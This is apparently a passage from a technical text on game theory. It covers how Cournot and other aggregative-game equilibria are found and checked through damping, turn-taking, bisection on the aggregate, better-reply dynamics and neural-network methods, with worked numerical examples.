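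Theocharis published this result in 1960. According to Puu's *On the stability of Cournot equilibrium when the number of competitors increases* (2008), Palander had already stated it in 1939, with the general condition for convergence that n − 1 times the slope of the best reply must be less than 1 in absolute value. If buyers' total spending is fixed, as in the contest with identical contestants, this product is −(n − 2)/2, so the cycle appears with four firms and the divergence with five.

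Puu objects to the usual reading of this result, that more competition makes a market unstable. Adding firms with constant unit costs does not turn a few large firms into many small ones, because each such firm can serve the whole market. Puu gives each firm a capacity limit that shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the instability disappears. Rising marginal costs have the same effect. Suppose the price is 12 − X and each of n firms has cost nx²/2, so that the industry can produce a total of X at a cost of X²/2 for any n. The best reply is then (12 − S)/(n + 2), and the factor −(n − 1)/(n + 2) is less than 1 in absolute value for every n.

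### Damping and taking turns

We can also change the procedure instead of the market by using damping, in which each player moves only part of the way to the best reply. If the firms move halfway from (5, 4, 3) to (2, 1, 0), they reach the equilibrium (3.5, 2.5, 1.5) in one step. From other starting points, the first step corrects the total but not every firm's output. For example, at (3, 3, 3) the best replies are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, so a halfway step leads to (2.75, 2.5, 2.25). The total is then 7.5, its equilibrium value, and the remaining errors shrink by a quarter in each round.

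If each firm moves only a fraction θ of the way to its best reply, each step multiplies the total's distance from equilibrium by 1 − θ(n + 1)/2, so the process converges if θ is below 4/(n + 1). Moving halfway is enough for up to six firms, but with seven the total cycles again. For any number of firms, a small enough θ gives convergence, though more slowly.

Another remedy is to let the firms reply one at a time, each to the others' latest outputs. In the table, the column for taking turns shows the outputs after all three firms have moved.

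| Round | Same time | Halfway | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 4, 3) | (5, 4, 3) | (5, 4, 3) |
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (3.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (2, 2.5, 2.25) |
| 2 | (5, 4, 3) | (3.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (3.13, 2.31, 1.78) |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | (3.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (3.45, 2.38, 1.58) |
| 4 | (5, 4, 3) | (3.5, 2.5, 1.5) | (3.52, 2.45, 1.52) |

Taking turns works because the market has an exact potential,

P(x) = 11x₁ + 10x₂ + 9x₃ − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² − x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃,

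which rises by exactly as much as the profit of the firm that moves. P is 25 at (5, 4, 3), and the first three moves raise it to 34, 36.25 and 36.81. Its maximum, at the equilibrium, is 38.5. P is also 25 at (2, 1, 0), so the gains that each firm would make by moving alone cancel out when all three move together. With linear demand and constant unit costs, such a potential exists for any number of firms, so taking turns converges for four firms or forty.

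### Bisection on the total

Bisection searches over the total instead of following the players' replies. Suppose every backward reply Rᵢ is a function, and let

G(X) = ΣRᵢ(X) − X.

The equilibrium totals are the zeros of G. We find one in three steps:

1. Find a total L at which G is positive and a higher total H at which it is negative.
2. Compute G at the midpoint of L and H. If it is positive, the midpoint becomes the new L, and if it is negative, the new H. Repeat until G is zero or the interval is as short as we need.
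3. Recover the actions from xᵢ = Rᵢ(X).

In the three-firm market we can start with L = 6 and H = 10.

| X | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | G(X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Twenty bisection steps shorten the interval by a factor of about a million, regardless of the number of players. If the backward reply Rᵢ has no formula, a second bisection can find Rᵢ(X) as the zero of x − Bᵢ(X − x), which increases in x when the slope of Bᵢ is above −1. Backward replies may not exist at low totals, so the lower endpoint L should be at least the largest of the actions Bᵢ(0).

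The method is reliable if G is continuous and crosses zero once, as it does under strong concavity or when the shares Rᵢ(X)/X fall as X rises. G need not fall everywhere. In the contest, each backward reply Rᵢ rises before it falls, but G(X) = X(Σᵢ Rᵢ(X)/X − 1) still changes sign only once because the shares fall. Replacing Rᵢ with Tᵢ, the reply of a player who treats the aggregate as fixed, gives the Wardrop total instead of the Nash total.

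*Better-reply dynamics and global convergence to Nash equilibrium in aggregative games* (Dindoš and Mezzetti, 2006) links the computation of a fixed point to the players' own behaviour. Suppose each action xᵢ moves continuously towards the backward reply at the speed Rᵢ(X) − xᵢ. These speeds sum to G(X), so the total X rises where G is positive and falls where G is negative. Because X is a single number, it cannot cycle when it moves in this way, so the process always reaches an equilibrium if the slopes of the best replies are above −1.

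### Several crossings, and jumps

With more than one crossing, bisection finds one equilibrium and gives no sign of the others. Suppose a continuum of players all have the best reply 2m − ½ to an average of m, except that they never go below 0.1 or above 0.9. Bisection on the interval from 0 to 1 stops at the first midpoint, m = ½, which is an equilibrium. Evaluating G at several points reveals more:

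| m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(m) | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The three sign changes correspond to the equilibria 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. G has the same sign at 0 and 0.8 although two equilibria lie between them, so equal signs at two points do not rule out an equilibrium between them. Repeated best replies settle at 0.5 only if they start there. From 0.4 they lead to 0.3 and then 0.1, and from 0.6 they lead to 0.7 and then 0.9. Unless we know how fast G can change, a grid can still miss two crossings between neighbouring points, or a point where G touches zero without changing sign.

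If the interval shrinks but G does not approach zero, G has a jump. In the market with five firms and a fixed cost, suppose every firm chooses the larger of its two backward replies. G is then 2 at a total of 8 and close to −8 just above it, so bisection converges to 8 without finding a zero. We find the equilibrium with four open firms only by considering the full sets of replies.

Bisection on the largest replies can converge to a jump that is not an equilibrium. In the earlier example with a steeply falling best reply, it would converge to 5, although the equilibrium total is 4. To find the equilibrium total, we have to follow the folded graph of R₁ instead of its upper edge. This problem does not arise with a continuum of players, because Ω(m) contains every value across the jump.

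### Convergence in other games

When best replies have no formula, or when we want to know whether real players would find an equilibrium, we need results on where the players' own adjustments lead. Jensen's best-reply potentials give such a result for players who switch to best replies one at a time. If best replies are continuous and never rise with the others' actions, the players of a quasi-aggregative game approach Nash equilibria. The potential rises whenever a player replaces an action that is not a best reply with one that is, but it is bounded above, so the gains must shrink to zero. Any profile that the players keep returning close to must therefore be an equilibrium, since otherwise the potential would rise by at least a fixed amount each time they came near it.

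This argument requires unique best replies. In Kukushkin's game with ties, eight successive switches to best replies returned the players to where they started. The potential must also rise at every switch, which may not happen when players move simultaneously. In the three-player entry game, players who reply simultaneously alternate between all entering and all staying out, while players who reply in turn stop switching once two players are in.

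Simultaneous play can also avoid overshooting if each firm replies to the time average of its rivals' past output. As Dindoš and Mezzetti report, Thorlund-Petersen proved in 1990 that this process converges to the unique Nash equilibrium of a Cournot market with any number of firms, provided that best replies fall everywhere and price minus marginal cost falls with the firm's own output. Averaging is a form of damping, because in round k + 1 the average moves only 1/(k + 1) of the way toward the new reply. This weight eventually drops below 4/(n + 1) for any n.

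Dindoš and Mezzetti themselves study players who know much less. In each period, chance picks one player, who tries out a random action and keeps it only if it pays more than the current one. A firm that produces 5 and whose best reply is 2 would accept any output below 5. With probability one, the players converge to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point under these conditions:

- Each action comes from a closed, bounded interval, and payoffs are smooth and strictly quasi-concave in the player's own action.
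- ∂Dᵢ/∂x is negative everywhere, which keeps the slope of the best reply above −1.
- At every equilibrium that is stable under the continuous adjustment described above, the best replies of all players slope in the same direction.

The result also needs technical conditions that hold in almost all such games. There may be several equilibria, and replies may fall at one and rise at another. The three-firm market qualifies because all its replies fall. A contest in which one player accounts for more than half of the spending does not qualify, because that player's reply rises while the others' fall.

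The condition on slopes matters even with two players. In one counterexample, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Near it, player 1 chooses −β₁ times player 2's action, and player 2 chooses β₂ times player 1's. If β₂ is large enough, the players keep entering and leaving every small neighbourhood of the equilibrium forever. If they can choose only from a fine grid that includes 0, they reach the equilibrium in finite time, but the average time grows without limit as the grid becomes finer. A simulation on a grid can therefore converge even when play in the original game does not.

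Kukushkin (2017), in *Better response dynamics and Nash equilibrium in discontinuous games*, extends such results to discontinuous payoffs. The paper shows that in some aggregative games whose best replies satisfy monotonicity conditions, finitely many improvements by single players can bring a profile close to the set of equilibria. For symmetric games with finitely many actions, *Evolving Rules* (2025) proves that best-reply learning converges to the Nash equilibrium if raising the aggregate makes higher actions less attractive in a strict sense. The paper distinguishes this equilibrium from the aggregate-taking strategy, which is the common action in a symmetric Wardrop equilibrium.

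### How many steps?

None of these results bounds the number of steps. *Best-reply dynamics in large binary-choice anonymous games* (Babichenko, 2013) constructs a best-reply process that reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in O(n log n) steps in large games with n players, where each player has two actions and little influence on the others. *Fast Convergence of Best-Reply Dynamics in Aggregative Games* (Babichenko, 2018) extends the result to aggregative games with small influence and shows that the n log n order cannot be improved.

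*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (Becker, Fries and colleagues, 2025) gives the bound as n log n/ε² steps, up to a constant factor. After that many steps, no player can gain more than a constant times λε by changing strategy, where λ measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by four. For comparison, drawing one of 1,000 players at random each time takes about 7,500 draws on average to reach everyone.

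The players may leave an approximate equilibrium, but in the long run the fraction of time they spend away from approximate equilibria is exponentially small in n. Since each player barely affects the aggregate, these equilibria are also approximate Wardrop equilibria, with an error that vanishes as n grows.

### Averaging replies to a fixed aggregate

Control engineers often want thousands of devices, such as car chargers, to respond simultaneously to one broadcast signal. The coordinator announces an aggregate z, each device replies with its best action, and the coordinator moves z part of the way towards the resulting aggregate. If the process converges, each device is playing a best reply to the aggregate taken as fixed, so the result is a Wardrop equilibrium.

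In the market with two firms and the cost x²/2, each firm's reply to a fixed total X is 12 − X. Replacing X with the sum of the replies, 24 − 2X, doubles the error in each round. Moving X only halfway to that sum gives 12 − X/2, which takes the total from 6 to 9, 7.5, 8.25 and on towards the Wardrop total of 8. If the firms report their backward replies (12 − X)/2 instead, moving halfway reaches the Nash total of 6 in one step. The damping is the same in both cases, so the kind of reply determines which equilibrium we reach.

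*Decentralized Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Constrained Deterministic Mean Field Control* (2014) compares such averaged updates, called Mann iterations, with players replying in turn. Earlier results for both methods assumed that best replies are continuous and non-increasing, and those for averaging also required each action to be a single number. For quadratic costs, the paper gives conditions that include the earlier averaging result as a special case.

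De Persis and Grammatico (2020), in *Continuous-time integral dynamics for a class of aggregative games with coupling constraints*, describe a scheme in which the aggregate also adjusts continuously. Each player moves in the direction that lowers its cost, taking a signal σ as given, while a coordinator moves σ towards the average action at a rate k. If the players share a constraint, such as the capacity of a cable, the coordinator also broadcasts a price that rises while they exceed it. The process converges to a Wardrop equilibrium from any starting point under two conditions. Costs must be strongly convex in the player's own action, with a modulus μ greater than the sensitivity ℓ of marginal costs to the aggregate, and k must lie between 2μ − ℓ − 2√(μ(μ − ℓ)) and 2μ − ℓ + 2√(μ(μ − ℓ)).

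For the payoff (12 − a)x − x², where a is the average action, μ is 2 and ℓ is 1, so any k from 0.18 to 5.8 works. Each player then changes x at the rate 12 − σ − 2x, and the actions converge to the Wardrop action, 4. If each player adds −x/N to this rate to account for the effect of their own action on the average, the actions converge to the Nash action, 12/(3 + 1/N). De Persis and Grammatico prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium for dynamics of this kind under similar conditions.

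When no coordinator is available, players can exchange information over a network and use best replies. *Distributed convergence to Nash equilibria in network and average aggregative games* gives conditions on costs and on the network under which they reach a Nash equilibrium. Jacquot and Wan regard extending such adjustment processes to a continuum of players with infinitely many types as an open task. Joint constraints make this harder, because the processes rely on players changing their actions one at a time.

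### Exact equilibria of budget games

The methods so far approach an equilibrium but may not reach it. Exact computation can be hard because some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have a single equilibrium whose probabilities are irrational. Approximation is probably hard in general too. Becker and colleagues recall that it is PPAD-hard even for two players, so a fast method for it would also solve a large class of fixed-point problems that have no known fast method. The problem can still be hard when payoffs depend only on totals. For example, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete when companies split their traffic between routes and each company has its own linear delay costs.

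Becker and colleagues identify a class of games in which exact Nash equilibria are easy to compute. Each of n citizens controls an equal share of a public budget, divides it among projects, and cares only about the total that each project receives. They give polynomial-time algorithms for four types of preferences. If payoffs are linear in the totals, solving one linear program is enough. In another type, citizens care only about the project that falls furthest short of its ideal proportion, and in a third, they want the totals to be as close as possible to their ideal division.

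With two projects and preferences of the last type, we can solve the game by hand. Three citizens each control a third of the budget and want project 1 to receive 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 of it. A citizen gives project 1 their whole share if its total is below their ideal and nothing if it is above. The contributions sum to 2/3 for totals between 0.2 and 0.5, and to 1/3 for totals between 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5 the sum drops from above the total to below it, and the second citizen is content with any contribution. In equilibrium the first citizen gives 0, the third gives 1/3, and the second gives the remaining 1/6. As far as Becker and colleagues know, it is an open question whether a polynomial-time method exists for finding exact equilibria in all aggregative games with continuous actions and a single total.

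### Guarding against a wrong aggregate

A Wardrop equilibrium assumes that every player predicts the aggregate correctly. In *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026), Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues let each player prepare for the worst distribution of the aggregate within distance r of the actual one. If r is zero, this gives the ordinary Wardrop equilibrium, and if r is very large, every player prepares for the worst possible aggregate.

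For the payoff (12 − a)x − x² used earlier, the worst case is an average of a + r, so the best reply is (12 − a − r)/2 and the equilibrium action is 4 − r/3. With r = 0 everyone chooses 4 and earns 16. With r = 3 everyone chooses 3 and earns 18, the most they can all earn by choosing the same action. Caution leads each player to choose a lower action, which raises the others' payoffs. Feik and colleagues find the same effect in a model of electric car charging, where guarding against errors can lower everyone's costs.

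An equilibrium exists if action sets are compact and convex and costs are continuous and convex in the player's own action. Worst-case costs may have kinks, so the proof uses Kakutani's theorem instead of derivatives. The problem can also be turned into an ordinary Wardrop problem with one extra variable per player. To compute an equilibrium, each player takes a damped best reply. If this algorithm converges, the result is an equilibrium, but the analysis does not establish when it converges.

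### Learning a profile for infinitely many players

A profile for a continuum of players is a function, which a computer cannot store point by point. *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) represents it as a neural network that maps a player's label to that player's action. Each training step draws a player at random and adjusts the network to raise that player's payoff, holding the others' actions fixed. Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth functions, so the inputs first pass through sine waves, which makes it easier to represent neighbouring players who act differently.

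One of Martin and Sandholm's test games is a market with price 2 − 1.8Q, where Q is average output, and unit costs that rise and fall several times along the interval of firms. In equilibrium, firms whose costs are below the price produce as much as they can and the others produce nothing. Bisection on Q would solve this game. The network is more useful in another of their markets, where each firm's price depends mostly on the output of nearby firms, so there is no single aggregate to search over. In both markets, the average gain from deviating fell towards zero during training. Martin and Sandholm give no general proof of convergence, so we must check each result after training.

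### Checking a claimed solution

Checking whether a profile is an equilibrium is usually much easier than finding one, and the check does not depend on how the profile was obtained. Small changes from one round to the next do not show that the actions are near an equilibrium. If the weight on new replies shrinks like 1/k, where k is the round number, the actions barely move after a thousand rounds, even if they are far from an equilibrium. Three tests check the definition of equilibrium directly.

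1. **Feasibility.** Every action must belong to the player's action set. Firm 3 cannot produce −3, the output that the formula for its backward reply gave when its unit cost was 9. With a continuum of players, the profile must also be measurable and have a finite integral.
2. **Consistency of the aggregate.** We add up the actions and compare the result with the aggregate we used to compute them. If we stop a bisection in the three-firm market at X = 7.4, the backward replies are 3.6, 2.6 and 1.6, and they sum to 7.8. An error of 0.1 in the total has become a gap of 0.4.
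3. **The largest gain from deviating.** For each player, we compute the highest payoff available against the others' actual behaviour and subtract the current payoff. At (3.6, 2.6, 1.6) the best replies are 3.4, 2.4 and 1.4, and each firm would gain 0.2² = 0.04 by switching, so the profile is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.04.

In the third test, the total must change with a player's deviation when checking for a Nash equilibrium and stay fixed when checking for a Wardrop equilibrium. In the two-firm market, outputs of 4 and 4 pass the Wardrop test with a gain of zero but fail the Nash test, since each firm could gain 2⅔ by changing its output alone.

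The search for a better action must cover the whole action set. For example, if the government now buys any amount at 1.1 from the firm that can produce up to 9 units without cost and sells at the price 6 − X, an output of 3 satisfies the first-order condition and earns 9, but an output of 9 earns 9.9. If we search a grid with spacing h and payoffs change by at most K per unit of action, the largest possible gain exceeds the largest gain found on the grid by at most Kh/2.

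Martin and Sandholm define both the largest gain and the average gain across players. An average of 0.01 among 100 players could mean that one player gains 1 and the rest nothing, so only the largest gain shows whether every player is close to a best reply. Even when the largest gain is small, the profile may be far from any equilibrium, as in the game where everyone receives the average choice. If the game is strongly monotone, a small largest gain limits this distance. In the three-firm market, each output in (3.6, 2.6, 1.6) is 0.1 from its equilibrium value.
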